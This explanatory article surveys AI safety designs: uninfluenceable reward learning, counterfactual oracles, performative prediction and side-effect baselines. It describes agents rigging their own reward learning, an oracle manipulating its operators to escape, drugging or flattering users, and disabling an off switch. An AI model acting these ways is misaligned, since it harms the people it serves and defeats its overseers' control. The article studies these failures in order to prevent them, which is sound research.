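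Shah thinks the underlying fault is ordinary. Suppose a robot infers what Alice likes from what she eats. Alice prefers apples, and the robot finds a firm apple easier to grasp than a banana. If the robot's reward depends on its own conclusions about her, it will learn to throw away the bananas, watch her eat an apple and conclude that she likes apples. Alice's tastes are unambiguous, but the rule for inferring them is too crude, since a sensible observer wouldn't read much into what someone eats when there is nothing else to eat. Shah thinks the robot learns to trick this rule because training improves its actions but not the rule. He would prefer to train both together.

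### Repairing a process with a default policy

Armstrong and colleagues show that a default policy can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The recipe is short. Take an environment, imagine the default policy running in it from start to finish, and apply the original learning process to the histories that result. This gives a probability for each reward function in that environment:

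P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(*h* | π, μ) × P(R | *h*, ρ)

Here π is the default policy and the sum runs over complete histories. We repeat this calculation for every environment. The real agent then weights the environments by how likely they are, given what it has seen.

No further proof is needed, because the recipe produces an η, which is what the definition requires. The agent's actual policy does not appear in the formula. If the child's default policy is "ask the mother", then under the repaired process the right career is whatever the mother would say. The child can still ask the father, but his answer now counts only as evidence about hers.

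Another repair, which is purely algebraic, makes a process unriggable by adding a correction to the learned reward function after each action. The correction can produce odd reward functions that lie outside the range of the original ones. Suppose one action always gives the agent the banker function, and another gives it banker or doctor by a coin flip. If the first action is the default, the correction has to bring the average after the second action back to pure banker. The agent then gets 1½ × banker − ½ × doctor if the flip gives banker, and ½ × banker + ½ × doctor if it gives doctor. The default-policy repair never goes outside the original range, because it only changes the probabilities of the original functions.

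Both repairs require a lot of work from the designers. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so the designers have to do much of the work rigorously before the agent starts. They also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the machine can apply to the world, which the paper does not address.

An uninfluenceable learning process does not protect people from everything the agent might do to them. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* described an agent with a permanently fixed reward function that counts how often its human teacher smiles. The learning process is trivially uninfluenceable because nothing the agent does can change that function, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

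### Four tests on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues turned the parents example into a grid four squares wide and three high to see the difference in behaviour. The middle row holds, from west to east, the father, the agent's starting square, an empty square and the mother. Money lies just north of the start and a stethoscope just south of it. The banker function gives 10 for entering the money square, the doctor function gives 1 for entering the stethoscope square, and both subtract 0.1 for every move. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall or has taken ten steps.

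The agent asks a parent by stepping onto that parent's square, and the first answer is final. An agent that asks nobody keeps ½ banker + ½ doctor as its reward function, so it values the money at 5.

The standard agent uses this process as it stands. The counterfactual agent uses the repaired version, with a default policy of moving east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall. Its correct career is therefore whatever the mother would say. The researchers trained both by Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to from each situation. They ran it 1,000 times for each setup and compared the policies it settled on:

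| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Score it counts | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four worlds equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
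| Parents agree; both careers equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

The top row shows pointless checking. Both agents know in advance what each parent would say. The counterfactual agent goes one step north and scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent knows that the mother would say "banker", but its reward function changes only if she says it. Without her answer, going straight north would score only 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. So it walks two squares east, two back and one north, and scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. It sacrifices reward with certainty, because going straight north would have saved 0.4 under either reward function.

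In the next row, the standard agent asks neither parent. Both would say "doctor", and the counterfactual agent goes one step south for 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the standard agent asked, it would score at most 0.7, by asking the father and getting a reward of 1 in three moves. If it doesn't ask, it can take the money and score 4.9 by its own count. But the doctor function, which the agent knows it would have been given, gives no reward for money, so the agent's true score is −0.1.

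When all four worlds are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father, who is nearer. Asking him and fetching the right object takes three moves, so by its own reward the agent scores 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. The counterfactual agent has to ask the mother. This takes five moves in total, so it scores 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0, slightly more than the 4.9 it would expect from taking the money without asking. Judged by the mother's answer, the standard agent averages 2.45. It scores 9.7 if both parents say "banker", 0.7 if both say "doctor", and −0.3 in each of the two worlds where they disagree, because it fetches the wrong object.

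If the parents are certain to agree, the original process is already uninfluenceable, so the repair changes nothing and both agents ask the father. The counterfactual agent does not follow its default policy, because it can infer from the father's answer exactly what the mother's would have been.

The grid is tiny, and the agents know the probability of each world from the start, so these results illustrate the theory but give little evidence of how often a trained system would behave this way. The counterfactual agent was also bound to score well, because Armstrong and colleagues took the counterfactual process as the correct one and measured both agents against it.

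Treating the mother as the authority matters more for some rows than for others. When both parents say "doctor", the standard agent fails by either parent's judgement. When it goes to check what it already knows, it wastes 0.4 whichever parent is right. But when the four worlds are equally likely, the result depends entirely on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer is correct instead and both agents keep the same routes, the standard agent's true score is 5.2. The counterfactual agent scores 9.5 or 0.5 when the parents agree and −0.5 when they don't, for an average of 2.25. The tests show that the counterfactual agent is faithful to its default policy, but they give no reason to think that going to the mother was the right default.

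## How does a counterfactual oracle get useful answers from episodes nobody reads?

The agents on the grid could work out what the mother would have said because the researchers had told them how likely each possible world was. Outside a toy world, somebody has to find out what would have happened under the default policy. If the AI only answers questions, they can do this directly by carrying out the default policy every so often and seeing what happens.

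Such an AI, called an oracle, can influence the world only through the people who read its answers, but that influence could still be large. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping its operators' control, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead to its release. An ordinary oracle would then give such an answer whatever the question. Always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer removes its incentive to answer correctly along with its incentive to manipulate its operators.

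A counterfactual oracle earns reward only in episodes where its answer stays hidden, so the default policy is to show the answer to nobody.

### One episode

Someone might ask the oracle what a company's share price will be in three months. The oracle gives a number, and a random draw then determines what happens to it.

Usually the draw produces an episode in which the answer is read. The operators first shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, then read its answer. Because the episode is over before anyone sees the answer, nothing the readers do, including letting the oracle out, can add to its reward.

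Occasionally the draw produces an erased episode, in which no person ever sees the oracle's prediction. An automatic system stores the prediction, waits three months, looks up the share price in a source the operators chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close the prediction was.

The oracle has to commit to its number before the draw decides whether people will read it, so it can't give one answer to the scorer and another to people. When people do read an answer, they get the one the oracle chose to score well if nobody reads it.

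### Why the honest forecast pays best

Write F for the quantity in question, o for the oracle's output, and E for the event that the episode is erased. I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, a reward for predictions whose expected value is highest when the predictor reports its true expectation. Let 𝔼 stand for an expected value. Averaging over the draw gives

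𝔼[R] = P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − P(E)) × 0

The random device fixes P(E), so the oracle's choice of answer matters only through the expected score in erased episodes.

A common scoring rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Its expected value in an erased episode splits into two parts:

𝔼[S(F, o) | E] = −Var(F | E) − (𝔼[F | E] − o)²

The variance, Var, measures how unpredictable F is. Nobody reads o in an erased episode, so o can't change how F turns out, and the variance is the same whatever the oracle answers. The oracle can only shrink the other part, which disappears when

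o = 𝔼[F | E]

The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody ever reads the answer. If the share price would be 80 or 120 with equal probability, an answer of 100 has an expected squared error of 400. An answer of 120 is right half the time, but its expected squared error is 800.

If an ordinary oracle, whose answers people always read, is given the same scoring rule, both parts of the formula depend on o. The oracle can then lower its error by forecasting well or by giving an answer that makes the price easier to forecast. Everitt and colleagues describe an oracle that predicts a share will be worthless within a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the oracle gets full reward. Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, like the one for the counterfactual reward function. Its actual answer is scored against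 the outcome in the other copy of the world, where nobody read the answer.

Squared error belongs to a larger family of proper scoring rules:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

Here g is any smooth, strictly convex function (one that curves upwards) and g′ is its slope. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the general form to let the oracle choose what it reports on. Suppose people want to know the most likely winner of an election and that candidate's probability of winning. The oracle names a candidate and a probability o, and F is 1 if that candidate wins and 0 otherwise. Whichever candidate it names, it gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability honestly, and that score is g(o). If g also increases with o, the oracle does best by naming the favourite. With g(o) = o², naming a candidate with a 50% chance gives an expected score of 0.25, while naming one with a 20% chance gives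 0.04.

The derivation takes for granted that the scorer is secure and that the oracle aims only at reward within the current episode.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, investors and customers react, and a company's profit becomes

0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast

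A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when the oracle publishes a forecast of 6. A self-confirming prediction o must satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6 × o, which gives 10.5, or 1.75 times the undisturbed profit.

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

The oracle in the experiment was a small neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. It took in the identity of one company, predicted its profit, and learned only from erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted its squared error against the number of erased episodes so far. The error went to zero in erased episodes but not in read ones, because the network was learning what each company would earn without a published forecast.

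More training can't close that gap. Even when the network has learned the undisturbed profits perfectly, every published forecast is too low by 30% of the undisturbed profit. The mean squared error over all 26 companies is then about 19.

The published forecasts are still useful. Each actual profit is 1.3 times the forecast, so the forecasts rank the companies correctly, and a reader who knew the factor could correct for it. Real markets, however, don't react to forecasts by a known rule. The network also couldn't work out how its forecasts affected profits, so the experiment shows which quantity the training method teaches it to predict but doesn't test the design against an AI that can manipulate outcomes.

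### Random training episodes

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the design in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the correct answer, called the label. In online learning, it keeps learning while people use it. An erased episode is one randomly selected for training. Dai adds that the oracle must not influence the label. People may look at the question to produce the label, but the oracle's output must stay inaccessible until a program compares it with the label.

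The random draw does more than separate training cases from the cases where the system is used, which ordinary supervised learning also does. Suppose the operators in the 26-company example had instead trained the network on ten years of profits from before it existed. Nobody published its forecasts in those years, so two different systems would fit the record equally well. One forecasts what a company will earn if the forecast stays secret, and the other forecasts what the company will actually earn, including any effect of the forecast itself. After launch, one would answer 6 and the other 10.5. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out in a forum post on oracles that historical data leaves this choice open.

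A random draw, made after the system answers, decides whether anyone reads the answer. A system that answers 10.5 because it expects people to read its forecast will eventually give that answer in an episode where nobody does. The company then earns 6, so the forecast is 4.5 too high, and training pushes the system's next forecast down.

Paul Christiano makes the point more generally in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, with a person's judgement in place of a share price. Engineers normally collect examples, label them, train a system and deploy it. The examples may go out of date, or they may contain accidental patterns, as when every fraudulent invoice in the training set comes from the same office. Under Christiano's counterfactual oversight, the system handles each case as it comes up, and a random draw then decides whether a person labels it. If the system can't predict the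 draw, the labelled cases can't differ from the others in any way it could notice. A system that behaves well on the cases people check must therefore behave well on the rest.

Christiano expects this to be overkill for most purposes, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases. He finds the idea useful for thinking about very powerful systems because it is a version of common practice with almost no loopholes.

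Christiano's scheme differs from the oracle in a way that affects manipulation. He describes the learner as trying to do what an evaluator would rate highly. The evaluator has to look at a decision to rate it, so a merely persuasive decision might still earn a good rating. Under Dai's conditions, the person writes an answer without seeing the oracle's, and a program measures how far apart the two answers are.

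Neither scheme guarantees that the trained system aims only at its score in the current episode. Dai lists this as a remaining problem.

### Erasing the answer only in the plan

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) moves the erasure from the real world into the oracle's planning. His oracle learns a model of the world from its observations. It then alters the model to make a planning world, in which people see a blank screen whatever answer the oracle picks. It looks for the answer that best describes the future of the planning world and displays that answer on the real screen.

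People read every answer under this scheme, but the planning world depends on a blank screen, which never appears in the oracle's records. Holtman regards the random erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design as a special kind of exploration, which means trying actions to learn their effects. For an oracle without erasures, he suggests using past occasions when people asked about something else. An answer about rainfall gives people no information about the price of copper, so the price of copper on those days may show how it behaves when the screen is blank.

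But the days when people ask about rainfall may not be typical. If people tend to ask about copper when the copper market is in trouble, a record of the other days will be a poor guide to the days when they ask about copper. Random erasures don't have this bias, because the draw doesn't depend on the question.

### An answer about a different world

People read an answer only when it isn't erased, but the answer describes what would happen if it were. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, a post inviting readers to suggest questions for oracles, concedes that an answer "might not even mean anything real to us", since it concerns a world we don't live in. Suppose the oracle predicts that a bridge will be clear at five o'clock. The prediction may be right if it stays hidden, but if drivers read it and head for the bridge, the bridge will be crowded.

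The main objection to the design is that episodes nobody reads may not produce useful answers. How serious this is depends on what people want the answers for. Holtman observes that anyone who asks an oracle about future risks wants self-defeating predictions. A flood warning, for example, is meant to prevent the drownings it predicts.

In an invented version of the flood, 400 people will die without a warning. If the oracle publishes a forecast of o deaths, enough people leave to save o lives, so 400 − o people die. The counterfactual oracle answers 400, because that is how many would die if nobody read its answer. When people do read it, everyone leaves and nobody dies. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy answers 200, because 200 people then stay and die, which makes the forecast correct. In this example, the counterfactual oracle's answer is more useful because it prevents the deaths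 it predicts, which also makes it false.

However, one entry in Armstrong's contest notes that the oracle can't predict a disaster severe enough to destroy the oracle or the system that scores it. An erased episode that ends this way produces no reward, so such outcomes don't affect which answer scores best. Users could therefore be badly wrong if they take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

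The objection doesn't apply when the outcome doesn't react to the forecast, as with the time of an eclipse. For questions with a fixed list of possible answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke add a looser condition, which is that publishing the answer may change the world a little as long as the same answer stays correct. Forecasting that a certain film will be the year's most popular may sell a few more tickets, but if the film was going to be the most popular anyway, the answer is right whether or not anyone reads it. For such questions, a counterfactual oracle and an ordinary one would choose the same answer.

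A counterfactual oracle is unsuitable for questions where the reaction to the answer is large and people need to know what will really happen, such as next month's exchange rate or when to cross the bridge. The exception is when its users can estimate the reaction themselves.

### Forecasts that stay true when published

One alternative is to look for a forecast that allows for its own effect, like the 10.5 in the company experiment. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. They distinguish a performatively optimal prediction, which gets the best score once its own influence is counted, from a performatively stable one, which is the best response to the outcomes it produces and so needs no revision afterwards.

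Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply this to oracles. They use the term "fixed point" for a forecast that matches the oracle's belief about what will happen once the forecast is out. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability, p, of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their savings. The actual probability becomes

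p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

This equals p at three places, so a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% comes true. Here is how those forecasts and one other do under the quadratic scoring rule, a close relative of squared error in which higher is better:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
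| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The rule gives higher scores to forecasts near 0% or 100% when they nearly come true, and it scores a 10% and a 90% chance of ruin equally. Announcing that a run is certain earns the best score, even though that forecast is slightly wrong and does the bank's customers far more harm than the accurate forecast of 10%.

The same problem arises outside banking. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one for which only the honest forecast is best), there are cases with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities in the 948 runs that finished, and about 0.14 or more away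 in a quarter of them. For questions with two possible outcomes, special scoring rules can make the error as small as the designer likes if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the penalties then have to vary enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even with such a limit.

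Aiming for stability works better. The training procedure treats the latest outcomes as given, fits the forecast to them, publishes it, collects new outcomes and repeats. In the company experiment, this would move the forecast from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5. The final forecast matches the outcome that follows its publication, and the procedure isn't designed to favor one fixed point over another. Chance may determine which one it reaches. In the bank example, a first forecast just under 60% drifts down to 10%, while one just over 60% drifts up to 90%.

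Somebody could try to make the oracle choose the fixed point that is best for people. Hudson and Treutlein object that the oracle would then need the right goals for the world, which is the problem oracles were supposed to avoid. They worry even more about an oracle that picks the most predictable fixed point. Human life is chaotic, and the most predictable futures may be ones in which everybody is dead or controlled by a hostile AI. A counterfactual oracle doesn't have to choose between fixed points, because its forecast has no effect in an erased episode and there is only one right answer.

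### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a different way to build an AI that predicts events without steering them. The system, called Scientist AI, has no goals of its own and may output only its best estimate of a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. If there is a single best estimate, the system can't choose an answer for its effects. A forecast that influences its own outcome may not have a single best estimate, as the bank example shows.

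Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address that difficulty in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The core of their design, the Predictor, learns from a fixed dataset. The consequences of its published predictions don't feed back into the same training run, and the engineers may not use them to choose between versions of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The consequences may enter the dataset for a later Predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

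The design treats a published forecast as an intervention, something done to the world from outside. A surrounding program, the scaffold, gives the Predictor a separate question for each possible announcement, such as "If the system announced 10%, how likely would a run on the bank be?" Each question has one correct answer, so the Predictor never has to search for a fixed point. The scaffold then decides what to announce. If several forecasts would come true, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect, and these rules may favor the safer forecast. If none would, it can announce the one that comes closest. The scaffold also has the Predictor estimate how likely the announcement is to cause specified harms, and withholds it if the added risk is too high. For the bank, a sensible scaffold would announce 10%.

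Users of this system would get a forecast that stays accurate after they read it, which a counterfactual oracle doesn't offer. To make such forecasts, the Predictor must know how people respond to its announcements. A manipulator would need the same knowledge, and a counterfactual oracle can score perfectly without it. To prevent manipulation, Bengio and colleagues rely on the absence of any training signal that would reward it. Their formal argument depends on assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are and how training selects among them. Parts of the design are stated only as requirements, including the step that turns raw text into statements the Predictor can learn from. *AI Safety* (2026), a later summary, presents the Predictor as a supervisor for other AI systems, such as one that proposes to install a software patch. It still has to forecast the consequences of acting in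 that role, whereas the counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which nobody acts on its answer.

### What to ask

A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment and records the result in erased episodes, where nobody reads the oracle's answer. The quality of the scoring in those episodes limits the quality of the answers that people do read. Within that limit, the oracle can answer at any length, and the operators can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores.

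Armstrong's contest offered $1,000 for good questions. In one of his sample entries, the oracle predicts Google's share price next month and is scored by squared error. The programmers promise that if the answer is erased, they won't put the question to any oracle for a month. Without that promise, the answer might still reach the market.

Another example is choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The operators commit in advance that if the answer is erased, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and then compare them. They ask the oracle to predict which team would beat the others most consistently. An erased episode will rarely test the team the oracle named, so checking its advice would take a great many erased episodes.

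The random choice removes an incentive to mislead. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example with two actions, one that succeeds half the time and one a quarter of the time. The user takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user takes the better action, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the user takes the worse one, which is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the user never tries the better action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2011 proof by Chen and colleagues that a decision maker can get accurate forecasts by choosing at random, with some chance of taking every action. In Armstrong's version, the operators have to choose at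 random only in erased episodes, so they can fund the best team when they can read the answer.

The most popular idea was to have people do the work in erased episodes. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best questions for a counterfactual oracle asked what humans would have achieved if they had done a difficult job themselves. One entry by Dai, who won the prize, asks the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. If the answer is erased, the forum's members write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the prediction resembles the posts they rated highest. If it isn't erased, they can read the predicted posts now instead of spending time writing them. Dai argues that this is fairly safe because the oracle only shows people something like what they would have written anyway. One commenter asked what would happen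 if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate readers, and Dai suggested using a private forum instead.

A forum user called sandfort proposed that the oracle write a message from the future and choose when to deliver it. In a read episode, people receive the message at that time. In an erased episode, they receive nothing, and at the end a person enters the message they wish they had received and when they wish it had come. The scorer then compares the oracle's message and delivery time with the person's. People don't find out about the erasure until the end, so before the delivery time they behave the same in both kinds of episode. The message could contain whatever the person would most have liked to know, such as a scientific result or the location of a disaster.

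In entries like these, the label is a piece of human work, so the oracle can deliver people's conclusions earlier but can't improve on them. One entrant tried to get around this by letting the person in an erased episode ask the oracle smaller questions while working on the main one. That would let people tackle harder problems, but they would be reading some of the oracle's answers in an episode that was supposed to be free of its influence.

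## How does the choice of default policy change the agent's incentives?

The obvious default policy for a counterfactual oracle is to show its answer to nobody. An agent that acts in the world has no obvious default, so its designers have to pick one, and their choice can determine what the agent does.

### One world, four defaults

Take the career grid again, in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and suppose the agent knows this. Armstrong and colleagues ran their counterfactual agent only with the default of walking to the mother, but their repair accepts any default. The other rows here follow from the rewards on the grid:

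| Default policy | Resulting reward function | What the agent does | Its own score | Score by the mother's answer | Score by the father's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | Banker | Takes the money | 9.9 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Ask the father | Doctor | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ask nobody | ½ banker + ½ doctor | Takes the money | 4.9 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Move at random | About 0.41 banker + 0.59 doctor | Takes the money | About 4.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

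The parents hold the same opinions in every row, and the design prevents the agent from influencing its reward function in any of them. But whoever writes the default policy before the agent starts chooses that reward function, so the agent's career still depends on that choice.

Comparing the scores of different defaults does not show which parent is right, because the scores come from different reward functions. If engineers tried several defaults and kept the one with the highest score, they would pick the mother, because banking scores 9.9 and the alternative scores 0.9. They would be making the same mistake as the child who picks a parent for the sake of an easy career.

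Asking nobody is a seriously flawed default because it makes the learning process uninfluenceable only by preventing it from learning anything. If both parents would say "doctor", this default still produces an even mixture, and the agent still takes the money for 4.9. The standard agent did the same when it avoided asking a question whose answer it knew. Under this default, that behaviour is correct by definition, and nothing either parent says can change it.

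A default that moves in a random direction at each step isn't neutral either. It would reach the father first in about 27% of runs and the mother first in about 9%, so his opinion counts three times as much as hers because he stands nearer. In the other 64% it would ask nobody, usually because it steps onto the money or the stethoscope before reaching either parent.

### What each default would bring out

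Outside the grid, people don't have one fixed answer for anyone who approaches them. Suppose a household robot has to clean a kitchen with a marble worktop, which vinegar would damage. The owner knows this, but she would only think to mention it if she saw the robot pick up the vinegar.

If the default is that nobody ever switches the robot on, the owner cleans the kitchen herself and has no robot behaviour to comment on. This default worked in the envelope example because somebody was going to write a message anyway. It suits instructions that people would give unprompted, but it misses every reaction to what the robot does. The robot gains nothing by changing what the owner says today, though it may gain by finding out what she would have written.

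If the default policy is to stay switched on but silent, the robot would get some comments, mostly that it isn't working. A program trained on those comments would learn nothing about marble. It might learn that the owner dislikes idle robots, in which case the actual robot could score well by looking busy.

Everitt and colleagues use a default policy of going to the user and staying there. This works on the grid with rocks and diamonds because the user sets both weights as soon as the agent arrives, without first watching it make a mistake. The owner of a real kitchen would probably say something useful about the dishes and the floor, but she wouldn't mention the vinegar. The robot has a reason to learn how she would have answered, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with such a reason might forcefully interrogate the user.

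If the default policy were random action, the owner would see a much wider range of behaviour, occasionally involving a bottle of vinegar. But most of it would be meaningless, and she might switch the robot off within the hour. The robot would then have a reason to find out which accidents she would have seen first, since those would shape her comments.

Random behaviour can also change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), led by Micah Carroll, uses random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender. In its running example, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out under random recommendations, but they drifted in the opposite direction from where the trained systems pushed them.

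Using an earlier model, already in people's homes, as the default policy would give the designers the most information. It has cleaned real kitchens and owners have commented on its work, so the designers have records of at least some of the feedback. Those records probably include a complaint if the old model ever used vinegar on marble, but they won't cover anything that only the new model can do. The old model may also have shaped its users. If its makers trained it on customers' ratings, it may have learned to flatter them, and then the imagined feedback comes from people used to flattery. The new robot can't raise its score by making those people vainer, but it can raise it by behaving as they have come to expect. Strictly, such a model doesn't qualify as a default policy, because somebody optimised it.

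The designers could instead restart the default policy at every step from the present state, and score the robot by what the owner would say if it went quiet now. With the vinegar already on the marble, she would have a lot of feedback to give. But the robot could then benefit from any influence it had already had on her.

A default policy that does nothing influences nobody, but it also gives the owner nothing to comment on. A very active default policy produces useful comments, but living with such an active robot may have changed what the owner wants.

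The conflict is less severe than it first appears. The agent never has to carry out the default, so designers can choose one that would be a nuisance in practice, such as the concert robot's identity checks in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Also, nobody has tuned the default to raise the agent's reward. A robot following a fixed script might change its owner's tastes by accident, but it has no tendency to change them in ways that make its work easier.

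The concert default works well because only the customer's age matters, and checking identification reveals it. Designers who know which fact matters can build the default around it. In the kitchen, they would have to think of the vinegar in advance, in which case they could simply write a rule against it. Defaults are hardest to design for faults that nobody foresaw, which are the faults they are supposed to help with.

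### When should the imagined history begin?

Researchers who study side effects face a similar choice. They want an agent to do its task without needless damage, so they subtract a penalty for how far the world has moved from a reference state, called the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

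task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures the difference between the two states, for instance by how many situations the agent can no longer bring about, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They tried three baselines on small grids:

- the state in which the agent started
- the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning (the inaction baseline)
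- the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step only (the stepwise inaction baseline)

In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer while the agent crosses the room to a goal. The agent can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three measures of difference led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. Both inaction baselines prevented this, since the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

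The other belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting it off. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the agent did nothing and the vase broke, so a rescued vase counts as a difference at every later step. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevented it in every version because the agent is penalized for each change only once.

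A counterfactual reward function does not penalize the agent for departing from the default, so it gives the agent no reason to put the vase back. But as with methods that do penalize departures, the designer must decide when the imagined history should branch off from the actual one.

If the default policy branches off from the real history too early, the feedback it would have produced no longer fits the real situation. Suppose the designers start the default on the day the robot arrives, and in the third year the owner replaces the marble in her kitchen with oak because the robot pointed out the stains. In the imagined history, nobody pointed them out, so she still has marble. Her imagined feedback is about looking after stone, and the robot has to apply it to wood. The longer the robot works in the house, the more the real kitchen differs from the imagined one.

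Restarting the default at every step keeps the kitchens alike, but it also lets yesterday's flattery raise today's reward, through the owner's mood. In the notation of the twin network, the path is

A₁ → owner's mood → Θ̃₃ → R₃

Every restart lets the agent's actions affect the imagined world, which the original design prevents. Restarting the default policy once a year would be a compromise. The feedback would never be more than a year out of date, but the agent's influence during each year would start to count at the next restart.

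Krakovna and colleagues can restart their baseline safely because the agent is penalized for damage when it causes it. Without a further step, the agent could avoid the penalty when the damage is delayed. If it puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact at first, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. To catch this, the researchers run both states forward with the agent idle and compare the results. A feedback design has no such penalty, so an agent can flatter its owner on Monday and get a higher score on Tuesday. Designers could add a separate penalty for changing the owner, but then they would need to measure how much the agent had changed her.

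Doing nothing can also have drastic effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would crash the car. A stepwise penalty therefore doesn't punish the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it too. Letting go of the wheel would be just as useless as a default for feedback, because the passenger would give her views on crashing and none on her preferred route. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but they find it hard to define that baseline without reference to the task.

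The baseline also affected whether the agent let people switch it off. In another grid, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the two finer measures allowed this when they counted only lost options, but prevented it when they counted any change in options. This is probably because the shutdown goes ahead in the imagined history, so disabling the switch gives the agent more options and removes none. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent left the switch alone in every version.

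### Corrections that don't count

Suppose the kitchen robot's default policy is to go to the owner and wait. Instead, the robot starts wiping the marble with vinegar, and the owner tells it to stop.

Her complaint is strong evidence that she dislikes vinegar on marble, and the robot may understand this. But its score depends on what its reward function would have become if it had stood beside her all morning, in which case she would never have mentioned the subject. Unless the learning program can infer from her other comments that vinegar is a bad idea, that reward function would not penalize using it. If the function rewards removing limescale, the robot will keep wiping the marble with vinegar.

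Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which is hard to remove because it comes from the same property that makes the design safe. The reward function counts only feedback from the imagined history, in which the robot neither flattered anyone nor picked up the bottle of vinegar. It therefore leaves out comments the robot obtained by flattery, as people wanted, but it also leaves out an honest complaint about the vinegar, which people wanted it to count.

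The remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose lets people change the learning process itself. At each step, the agent plans as if the currently installed learning program will stay in place forever and as if the agent will carry out the whole plan itself. When somebody installs a new program, the agent starts planning with that one. Because its plans never account for a change of program, the agent has no reason to prevent or cause one.

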